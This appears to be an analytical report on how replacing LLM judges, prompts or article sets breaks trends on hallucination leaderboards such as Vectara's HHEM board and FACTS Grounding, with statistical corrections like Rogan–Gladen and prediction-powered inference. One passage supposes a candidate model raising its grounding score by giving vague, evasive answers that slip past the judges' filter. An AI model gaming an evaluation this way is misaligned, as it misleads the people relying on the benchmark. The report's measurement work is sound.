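One of Vectara's examples shows how much a score could change between versions of HHEM. A passage about the film *Boyhood* named neither its director nor its writer. A summary added that Richard Linklater directed it, which is true, and that he wrote it with Vanessa Taylor, which is false. The open version of HHEM-1.0 gave the summary 0.98, close to full support. HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26, well below the threshold under which a summary counts as a hallucination.

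The effect varied across models. The first column of rates comes from Vectara's table of 1 November 2023, and the second from its table of 12 August 2025.

| Model | HHEM-1.0 | HHEM-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |

The average summary length and answer rate for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Llama 2 7B are identical in both tables to one decimal place, so Vectara apparently rescored the summaries it already had. If it did, all the changes in these four models' hallucination rates came from the new judge, including the two-fifths fall for GPT-4 and the doubling for Llama 2 7B.

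HHEM-1.0's short input limit may explain part of the fall in GPT-4's measured hallucination rate. If the end of an article is cut off, the judge may flag statements that only the end supports. The rates for the smaller Llama models rose, which suggests that the new judge also detected errors the old one had missed.

The gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B grew from 2.6 points under the old judge to 9.5 under the new one. If each judge had the same error rates on both models' text, the published gap would be the true gap multiplied by the judge's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), and the old judge's J would be only about 27% of the new one's. Otherwise, at least one judge's error rates differed between the two models. The 27% is rough because the 2023 rates rest on a few dozen flagged summaries per model. Under either explanation, the 2023 gap was a poor measure of the difference between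 the models.

The break could easily mislead someone who kept the old numbers. eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* reported in January 2024 that GPT-4 hallucinated about 3% of the time. A reader who compared that with the 1.4% that Vectara listed for GPT-5 in August 2025 would conclude that OpenAI had halved its rate. Under HHEM-2.1, GPT-4's rate is 1.8%, so three-quarters of the apparent improvement came from the new judge. The remaining difference, about four summaries in 1,000, could be chance.

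### What a single judge shows from 2023 to 2025

Because Vectara rescored its older models, the August 2025 table offers a much better trend than a collection of old screenshots. It covers about two years of models with one judge, one prompt and one set of articles. These are the rates for one well-known model per company and year:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2, 17.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.2% |
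| Google | PaLM 2, 14.1% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 9.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June), 2.6% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B, 5.9% | Llama 3.1 70B, 5.0% | Llama 4 Maverick, 4.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 1.8% | GPT-4o, 1.5% | GPT-5 (high effort), 1.4% |

The large falls for Anthropic and Google can't come from a change of judge. They could reflect fewer true additions or a judge that makes different errors on newer text, but its errors on older and newer text would have to differ greatly to explain a fall from 17.4% to 4.6%. OpenAI's rates hardly moved. The choice of models also matters, since OpenAI's o3, another 2025 model, scored 6.8% and Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, scored 10.1%. Nielsen made his chart in February 2025, after the rescoring, so the first change of judge does not explain his downward line.

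Even this table may not rest on a fixed set of articles. Vectara said it calculated every rate from the 831 articles that all the models had summarized. But GPT-4o's 1.5% can't come from 831 summaries, since 12 hallucinated ones would give 1.4% and 13 would give 1.6%. Vectara must have used a different number of articles for at least some models. This is unlikely to affect the large differences, but it could affect those of a few tenths of a point.

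### The new articles of late 2025

By 2025 so many models had hallucination rates of 1% or 2% that their scores on the leaderboard barely differed. Vectara replaced the articles with longer and more varied ones, about half of them highly complex, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The new prompt forbids inference and limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. Vectara also now calculates each model's rate from whichever articles that model summarized. Its announcement didn't give HHEM's version number, so the judge may have changed too.

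Vectara tested many of the old board's models again. For five of them, the announcement gives a new rate or a lower limit:

| Model | August 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high effort, 4.9% at minimal | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% (January version), 7.7% (May version) | Above 10% |

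Flash Lite's hallucination rate rose by about a seventh from the old leaderboard to the new one, while gpt-oss-120b's more than quadrupled, so no single multiplier could convert old rates into new ones. The two models were too close to separate on the old leaderboard, but on the new one gpt-oss-120b's rate is at least three times Flash Lite's. GPT-5 and Flash Lite may also have switched order, depending on which effort setting Vectara used for GPT-5 on the new leaderboard.

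Some comparisons are still valid. Flash Lite did better than Grok 4 and the two versions of R1 on both leaderboards, so that finding doesn't depend on one set of articles. Models on the same leaderboard can also be compared, because they share a test and a judge. But comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.6% in August with Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% in late 2025 gives almost no evidence about whether Google's newer model hallucinates more, because the rates for unchanged models rose by as much.

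Vectara expected higher rates from harder articles, and it found them on longer and more complex ones. But that doesn't show how much of the rise came from the articles and how much from the prompt or the judge. The company could find out by giving a few models the old articles with the new prompt, and scoring both the old and the new summaries with the current HHEM. Vectara also left out models it considered no longer in broad use, which makes the 2023–2025 trend harder to extend.

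### The three judges of FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports more about its judges' errors. Google's leaderboard uses 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and a candidate model must answer only from that document. A judge marks a response accurate if the document supports every claim that needs support, so higher scores are better. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each score every response, and the leaderboard averages their results.

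A candidate model could get a high score by saying very little. If asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, it might reply that the company faced challenges. The three judge models therefore also check whether each response properly addresses the request, and a response counts as inaccurate if all three find it doesn't. This check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

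The filter probably catches few evasive answers. In a test on 450 labelled responses, the three judges had false-negative rates of 63%, 74% and 81%. The small number of disqualifications suggests that "positive" means evasive in this test. If so, GPT-4o caught 19% of the evasive answers, and a rule that requires all three judges to agree can't catch more than that. A newer model could still raise its score by learning to answer vaguely.

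To check the judges' main verdicts, Jacovi and colleagues compared them with human labels on 402 responses. About 87% of the responses were grounded, meaning fully supported. They tried seven prompts per judge and kept the best one for each. A false positive here is an ungrounded response that the judge marked as grounded.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
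| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro passed more than half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-4o caught the most but raised over three times as many false alarms as Gemini. The percentages imply only 62 ungrounded responses, so each figure in the first column could be off by about 12 points. The figures may also slightly overstate the judges' accuracy, because Jacovi and colleagues used the same responses to choose the prompts.

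The wording of the prompt affected the results as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o passed between 18% and 98% of the ungrounded responses, depending on which of the seven prompts it received. A leaderboard that kept GPT-4o but reworded its prompt would in effect be replacing its judge.

### How much one model's score depends on its judge

Jacovi and colleagues published each judge's scores separately. These are the percentages of accurate responses on the public half of the test, after disqualifications:

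| Candidate | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 86.4% | 84.8% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 86.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84.8% | 81.2% | 66.6% |
| o1-mini | 70.2% | 62.7% | 49.8% |

The same o1-mini responses score 20 points higher with Gemini as judge than with GPT-4o, nearly as large as the 22-point gap between first and last place on the leaderboard. If the leaderboard switched from GPT-4o to Gemini between one year and the next, Claude 3.5 Haiku would appear to improve by 18 points even though the model had not changed.

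The gaps between candidates depend on the judge too. Gemini 2.0 Flash leads o1-mini by 16 points with Gemini as judge and by 28 with GPT-4o. All three judges score o1-mini far lower than the other candidates, but they differ on whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of that difference may come from self-preference, which averaged about 3% in these scores.

### Version 2 of FACTS Grounding

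Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the same requests but replaced all three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised the judges' prompt. They tested old and new judges on 320 responses that people had labelled. The published precision and recall imply that 252 were grounded and 68 were not, which makes it possible to work out how each judge would have scored the whole set:

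| Judge and prompt | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses flagged | Score for the 320 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 58 of 68 | 3 of 252 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 48 of 68 | 29 of 252 | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 49 of 68 | 54 of 252 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76.6% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 64.1% |

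The new judges scored about 65 on macro-F1, the measure Cheng and colleagues used, which gives equal weight to the grounded and ungrounded classes. The old judges scored 53 to 60. The new judges scored higher because they caught more ungrounded responses, but GPT-5 also flagged more than a quarter of the grounded ones, a larger share than any old judge did.

Much of GPT-5's advantage came from the new prompt wording. GPT-5 passed 49 of the 68 ungrounded responses with the old wording, about as many as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 22 with the new wording.

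The three old judges would have given these responses an average score of 85.9%, and the two new ones 70.3%. The true figure, according to human labels, is 78.8%. Replacing the judges and the prompt therefore lowers the score of the same responses by almost 16 points.

That shift is larger than the apparent drop in the top score, from 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental in version 1 to 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in version 2. Someone who treated the two leaderboards as one series would conclude that the best models had become worse at keeping to a document. After accounting for the new judges, they may well have improved. The two papers don't provide enough evidence to tell, because no evaluated model appears in both sets of results. Scoring even one old model with the new judges would have helped.

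The old judges also passed a larger share of the ungrounded responses in the second validation set than in the first. GPT-4o's share rose from 32% to 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 45% to 72%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 56% to 85%. If the second set contains responses by later models, the errors in those responses may have been harder to detect. But the first test used the best prompt for each judge, which the second may not have done, and the annotators may have been stricter the second time. Having the old judges score both sets with identical prompts would rule out a difference in prompts as the explanation.

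### Whether a newer judge is a better one

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested the usual assumption among leaderboard operators that a later or larger model makes a better judge. It kept the candidates' responses fixed and changed only the judge, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. In three of the four datasets, the judge had to choose the better of two answers, and in the fourth it graded single answers on a three-level scale. None of the datasets tested for hallucination.

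Only the first step up in size, from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next, brought a reliable gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, and it also rose on pairs from Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the better answer. Of the 18 comparisons the researchers tested between successive judges, only these two remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On another dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 was no better than the smallest.

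No MiniMax release was reliably better or worse than the one before it, and their accuracies differed by at most 2.2 points. Replacing one release with another as the judge could still change the rates on a hallucination leaderboard, because judges with similar accuracy can make different errors. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time could disagree on as many as 40% of cases.

Newer judges also kept known biases. The smallest Qwen3 changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. The four MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%, and the newest, M2.7, changed the most, at 14.7%. A judge that scores one summary at a time can't have this bias, but the result shows that a later release may keep an old weakness or make it slightly worse.

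*Reliability without Validity*, the study of 21 judges, shows how much the value of an upgrade depends on the task. These are kappas against the reference labels on two of its benchmarks of paired answers:

| Earlier judge | Later judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | 0.45 to 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 to 0.48 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
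| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.43 to 0.38 | 0.47 to 0.37 |

MT-Bench records which of two chatbot replies people preferred, while JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 as the judge made almost no difference on MT-Bench but greatly improved results on JudgeBench, while the newer small model did worse than its predecessor on both. Checking a summary against a source is more like JudgeBench than MT-Bench, so newer judges may well be better at it. A leaderboard's maintainers would still need to test that on their own material.

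The study also found that a judge can be both consistent and biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges in version 2 of FACTS Grounding, gave nearly the same verdicts when it rescored the same pairs, yet favoured one position by 12.5 points. Checking only whether a new judge repeats its own verdicts would not reveal this bias.

### How far a panel protects a trend

A panel of judges works well when its members make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly mistakes correlate when the same model votes several times. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

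If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the vote is right 80.7% of the time under the model that Yang and colleagues fitted to their data, so the four extra judges add less than one percentage point. In the experiment, taking five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

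Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so judges from different makers can still make the same mistakes. If the three judges in FACTS Grounding's first panel missed ungrounded responses independently, which is the best case, all three would pass about 8% of those responses. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, all three would pass 32%. Jacovi and colleagues could calculate the real figure from their validation data.

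A panel reduces the effect of replacing one judge. If one of three judges is replaced by one that scores 15 points lower, the average drops by only 5. But a panel doesn't help when the operator replaces every judge at once, as happened with FACTS Grounding. A single judge may be enough for simple verdicts, though. On short factual questions with known answers, Cheng and colleagues got the same ranking from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone as from a panel that added o3 and Grok 4.

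### Harsher and softer versions of the same judge

Severity, a judge's consistent tendency to score harder or softer than a reference, can distort a trend even if every judge ranks responses equally well. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured severity on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Twelve language models marked each essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli preregistered the main tests, fixing the hypotheses and criteria before collecting the data.

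The judges' correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest judge averaged 219 points below the most lenient one on the same essays. Correlation can't reveal this kind of difference because it doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay.

Five comparisons involved an older and a newer model from one company:

| Change of judge | Average change in marks |
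|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet's grading became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next, so an operator can't assume that updates always move scores in the same direction. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen marks fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation even if its pupils' writing had stayed the same.

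Sunkavalli also found no significant reversal in a leaderboard after adjusting for severity. However, that leaderboard ranked the judges by their agreement with people, not the models being judged. The test could also detect only changes in agreement larger than about 0.11, while the largest reversal was 0.029. The result therefore doesn't show that a ranking of candidate models would hold under a different judge.

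Grading essays differs from judging hallucinations, since a judge has more freedom in assessing style and argument than in checking a date. But a judge's severity affects both essay pass rates and hallucination rates, because both depend on a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays got a passing mark from humans but a failing one from the harshest of the cheap judges.

Sunkavalli tested whether an anchor set, a fixed group of essays with human marks, could correct such shifts. Subtracting each judge's average error on 100 anchor essays cut the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Using only ten anchors cut it to 167. For the harsh judge, the share of essays wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%, but 16% now wrongly passed. The correction removed the judge's average bias but not its disagreements about particular essays.

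The correction worked much better for averages. With 100 anchors for each version, the false 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 shrank to 0.1 points on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. This result is more relevant to leaderboards, which also report averages. But a uniform correction can fail if a judge's severity depends on the quality of the work. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher towards good essays than towards weak ones, and on a third the pattern was reversed.

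Operators can also use anchors to detect that a judge has changed. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. A hallucination leaderboard would need many more items, because a yes/no verdict gives less information than a mark out of 1,000. Suppose that, out of all summaries, a new judge flags 2% that the old one passed and passes 1% that the old one flagged. The published rate would rise by one percentage point, and the operator would need to rescore about 2,350 summaries for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

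### Judges that change behind the same name

A leaderboard's judge may also give different verdicts when the operator has changed nothing. Many prompted judges run on another company's servers, and the operator knows them only by a model name. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent 100 identical requests to one such judge at least 24 hours apart, each asking it to rank ten candidates. They had decided in advance to require 99 identical rankings but got 78. The recorded information about the model had not changed.

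In a follow-up test, repeated requests gave the same ranking about 80% of the time whether they came on the same day or on different days, so an overnight update doesn't seem to have been the cause. Four providers showed similar instability, with typical agreement between 74% and 88%. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly alter a model's calculations even at its most predictable setting. Running the model on the researchers' own server with software designed to prevent this helped only when the server wasn't busy.

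Comparing complete rankings exaggerates the problem because one swap between two nearly equal candidates makes the whole ranking count as different. The judge's first choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, and the judge put 98.6% of all pairs in the same order. In an earlier test, the model's estimated probabilities typically moved by less than 0.01, but the candidates were often so close that even this changed their order.

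On a hallucination leaderboard, small random changes in a judge's scores matter only for responses near the threshold, and their effects largely cancel out. If a judge randomly changed 1% of its verdicts on 7,731 summaries, about 77 verdicts would change, some in each direction, and the published rate would typically move by only about 0.1 percentage points.

A real update behind an unchanged name would be more serious because its effects need not cancel out. Vectara suspected that OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in this way. When it tested them as hallucination judges, their precision (the share of flags that were right) and sensitivity (the share of hallucinations flagged) were nearly swapped compared with an earlier paper that used the same prompt. An update is possible, but a simple mistake could produce the same pattern, because giving the scoring software the human labels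 and the judge's verdicts in the wrong order swaps precision and sensitivity exactly.

HHEM avoids part of this risk because Vectara controls its own judge and can keep old versions. An operator whose judge is hosted by another company may not be able to keep them. During Sunkavalli's study, the hosting platform withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. A leaderboard that had used that model as its judge could not have continued to score new candidates with it.

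## How scores from different generations can be put on one scale

If a leaderboard's operator can no longer use its judge but has saved the text of every response, they can still compare older and newer models by rescoring all the responses with a new judge. Vectara seems to have done this rescoring when it replaced HHEM-1.0. Rescoring needs no annotators or new responses, so an operator has little reason to skip it.

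If the articles or prompt change, rescoring the old summaries can't make the scores comparable. The operator has to have some older models summarize the new articles under the new prompt before the models' makers withdraw them.

Rescoring also leaves the judge's unequal errors in place. In the earlier example of a false improvement, the published rate fell from 12.5% to 10.5% only because the judge's sensitivity was 0.8 for the older models and 0.6 for the newer ones. Rescoring with the same judge would give the same two rates.

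Scores from two judges can partly test whether each judge has the same error rates on every candidate. If so, both sets of published rates rise in a straight line with the true rates, and one judge's rates plotted against the other's should also form a straight line, apart from chance. Clear departures from the line mean that at least one judge's error rates differ between candidates. The four Vectara models whose summaries seem identical under both versions of HHEM lie within about 0.6 points of such a line on the old judge's scale, which chance could explain. But a good fit is weak evidence that error rates are constant, because two judges with the same bias would also produce a line.

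### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Once people have measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the published rate can be solved for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (published rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the false improvement, with a specificity of 0.95 in both generations, it gives

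older: (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%

newer: (0.105 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.055 / 0.55 = 10%

The correction removes the false improvement only because it uses each generation's own error rates. If the operator used the older models' sensitivity for both generations, the newer models' corrected rate would be 7.3%, and the false improvement would grow from 2 points to 2.7.

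In real data, correcting one model's score with a judge's error rates on another model can make the score less accurate, even when the models are about the same age. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had an annotator check 900 answers to factual questions from three small models. The judge GPT-5 mini, told to look for factual errors, caught 84% of the wrong answers from both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but it wrongly flagged 9% of Llama's correct answers and 22% of Mistral's. The annotator found errors in 51.0% of Mistral's answers, and the judge flagged 53.7%. Correcting the judge's figure with the error rates measured on Llama gives 59.3%, which is further from the annotator's figure than the uncorrected score.

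On Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Qwen ahead by 33 points under one judge and 22 under the other. Using separate error rates for each model removed this confident mistake, but with Mistral Large as judge the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.094 for Gemma 3, so it magnified small errors in the inputs about tenfold.

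Correcting for a judge's errors can fail when the true hallucination rate is low, even if the judge is good. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each item existed in the catalogue. For films, the judge put the share of invented items between 0.6% and 2.7%. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four rates were below zero. Ravikumar blames the labelled sample, which had only three films from outside the catalogue, but the published figures point to the judge's false-alarm rate. They imply that the judge wrongly flagged one of the 40 real films and made no other errors on the 43 labelled films. That is a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, higher than three of the four rates being corrected. Because it is based on one case in 40, the true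 false-alarm rate could be anything from about 0.1% to 13%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula on a larger scale, using 164 labelled pairs to correct a judge's verdicts on whether items from different reviewers were similar, across 65,704 pairs. It sets negative results to zero and lists as a limitation that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same algebra to convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports. If a company will accept a true hallucination rate of at most 5%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 should flag no more than 8.75% of responses. If the judge's sensitivity on a newer model is 0.6, the limit drops to 7.75%.

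### How uncertain a corrected rate is

A corrected rate inherits the sampling error of three estimates: the published rate *p*, the sensitivity and the specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance, which in this report's terms is

Var = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + *h*² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here *h* is the corrected rate, *n* is the number of scored responses, *m*₀ is the number of labelled responses that are consistent, and *m*₁ is the number that are hallucinated.

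In the example, the older generation has 1,000 scored responses, a sensitivity of 0.8 estimated from 100 hallucinated responses, and a specificity of 0.95 estimated from 300 consistent ones. The three terms in the brackets are 0.000109, 0.000128 and 0.000016. Their sum divided by 0.75² is 0.00045, whose square root is 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 10% ± 4.2 points for the corrected rate.

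About half of the variance comes from estimating the specificity and only 6% from estimating the sensitivity, so when hallucinations are rare, most of the labels should go to consistent responses. Scoring all 7,731 articles in Vectara's current collection would still leave an interval of ±3.3 points. The newer generation's interval is wider, at ±5.6 points, because the judge is less accurate on its text. The corrected difference between the generations is therefore 0 ± 7.0 points, which doesn't rule out a fall in the hallucination rate from 10% to 4%.

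These intervals are large compared with the gaps on a leaderboard. The 15 best models in Stanford HAI's 2026 report are within 3.6 points of one another. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also notes that leading models often differ by only a few percentage points.

The example somewhat understates the accuracy of the best judges. If a judge is better than chance, the rate it measures can't be lower than its false-alarm rate, so GPT-5's 1.4% on Vectara's old board implies that the judge's specificity was about 98.6% or more on those summaries. If specificity is 99%, the true rate is 3% and the judge scores all 7,731 articles, the same number of labels gives an uncertainty of ±1.5 points. That would be enough to separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not to separate most models from those ranked next to them.

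If the true rate is 10%, annotators have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen responses to find 100 hallucinated ones. Those labels alone would give the true rate to within 1.9 points, so the operator would not need the judge. Labelling mostly flagged responses is quicker, but the operator must then weight the results. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns of a related mistake, in which error rates from a convenient validation set give the wrong correction because the judge's errors are concentrated in material that counts for more in the full collection. It recommends drawing the labelled cases by the same random procedure as the rest.

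### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of a random sample. People label the sample and the judge scores it too. The evaluator then subtracts the judge's average error on the sample from its rate on the unlabelled responses:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled responses − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

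Suppose the judge flags 12.5% of 1,000 unlabelled responses. On a labelled sample of 400, it flags 50 (12.5%) and people flag 40 (10%), a difference of 2.5 points. The estimated hallucination rate is 12.5 − 2.5 = 10%. The method doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and on average it gives the right answer however bad the judge is.

A bad judge does add noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

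estimated rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled responses − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the λ that makes the variance smallest. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive variances for these methods and prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. With a true rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.95 and 400 randomly chosen human labels, the 95% intervals are:

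| Method | 1,000 other responses scored | Unlimited responses scored |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.9 points | ±2.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.2 points | ±3.2 points |
| PPI | ±3.2 points | ±2.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.4 points | ±2.2 points |

In this example, 400 human labels give a more precise estimate on their own than when they are used to correct the judge's scores with the Rogan–Gladen method, even if the number of judge scores is unlimited. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone. None of the seven judges it tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for this, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

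PPI++ beats human labels alone, but not by much. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. On a hallucination leaderboard, that condition holds whenever the judge misclassifies at least as many responses as the candidate hallucinates. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

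The gain also shrinks as models improve. It depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, which is 0.46 for the judge in the table. If the true hallucination rate falls from 10% to 2% while the judge's error rates stay the same, the squared correlation falls to 0.18, because most of the judge's flags are then false alarms. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using above 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2, so this judge would no longer be usable.

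Arawjo's simulations also show that scores need correcting even when the judge agrees well with people. Significance tests on raw judge scores produced more false findings, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo's software does not report statistics based on fewer than 15 human labels. A hallucination leaderboard needs far more than 15, since 15 random responses from a model with a 5% hallucination rate would usually contain one hallucination or none.

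Results with small samples are mixed. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used PPI to rank models on hard science and mathematics questions with only 5% of the items labelled. The rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.77 and 0.79 on two of the benchmarks, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time. Most versions of PPI assume that the evaluator fixed the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to cases where earlier results determine which models people compare next, for example when an operator concentrates labelling on close contests.

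### Whether labels can serve more than one generation

The two methods fail differently when an operator reuses old labels. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 for every model, and the true hallucination rate falls from 10% in the older models to 4% in the newer ones. The judge's raw score for the newer models is then 8%. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates corrects this to 4%. PPI with the old labels gives 5.5%, because it subtracts the 2.5 points by which the judge overestimated the old rate. That overestimate no longer applies, since a judge's average error depends on how common hallucinations are.

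That is the main argument for Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and it is sound if the judge's error rates stay the same, but they may change across generations. An operator needs new labels to find out, and PPI++ makes better use of those labels than Rogan–Gladen does. With 400 new random labels and 1,000 other scored responses per generation, PPI++ would estimate the difference in the false-improvement example to within 3.6 points, compared with about 7 for Rogan–Gladen. Fiedler also found PPI++ with separate labels for each model the most dependable choice, but it could not make up for a poor judge. In biology, it put Gemma 3 ahead by about 14 points, nearly three times the true gap.

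None of these corrections can be more accurate than the annotators' labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that annotators' errors distort a rate in the same way as a judge's errors, and that the same algebra removes the distortion if the annotators' error rates have been measured. If annotators catch 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 2% of consistent responses, a true fall from 10% to 4% will be measured as a fall from 10.8% to 5.5%. More careful readers have to check the annotators' labels to measure those error rates.

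### Linking tests with anchors

Examination boards have a similar problem when this year's paper has different questions from last year's. They repeat some old questions, called the anchor, in the new paper. If this year's pupils do as well as last year's on the anchor but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder, and the board adjusts the marks, a process called equating.

A leaderboard that replaces its articles can keep a few hundred old ones in the new collection as an anchor. If it replaces its judge, the anchor can be a fixed set of stored responses that both judges score. The simplest adjustment is to shift scores by the average difference between the two sets. Sunkavalli used this method to remove nearly all of a false 133-point drop in essay marks, and recommends rescoring the anchor on a schedule and equating again before mixing scores from different versions.

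The adjustment is right only if changing the judge shifts scores on the anchor responses by the same amount as scores on other responses. Suppose all the anchor responses come from older models. The old judge flagged 12% of them and the new judge flags 9%, so the operator adds 3 percentage points to the new judge's scores. But both judges would flag 7% of the newest models' responses. The adjustment raises that to 10%, so the leaderboard shows a fall from 12% to 10%, when the old judge's scores would have fallen from 12% to 7%.

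Relying on a single anchor model appears to be risky in practice. When Vectara rescored models with a new judge, GPT-4's hallucination rate fell by 1.2 points and Llama 2 7B's rose by 5.7. An operator who used only one of them as an anchor would have adjusted the other's rate in the wrong direction.

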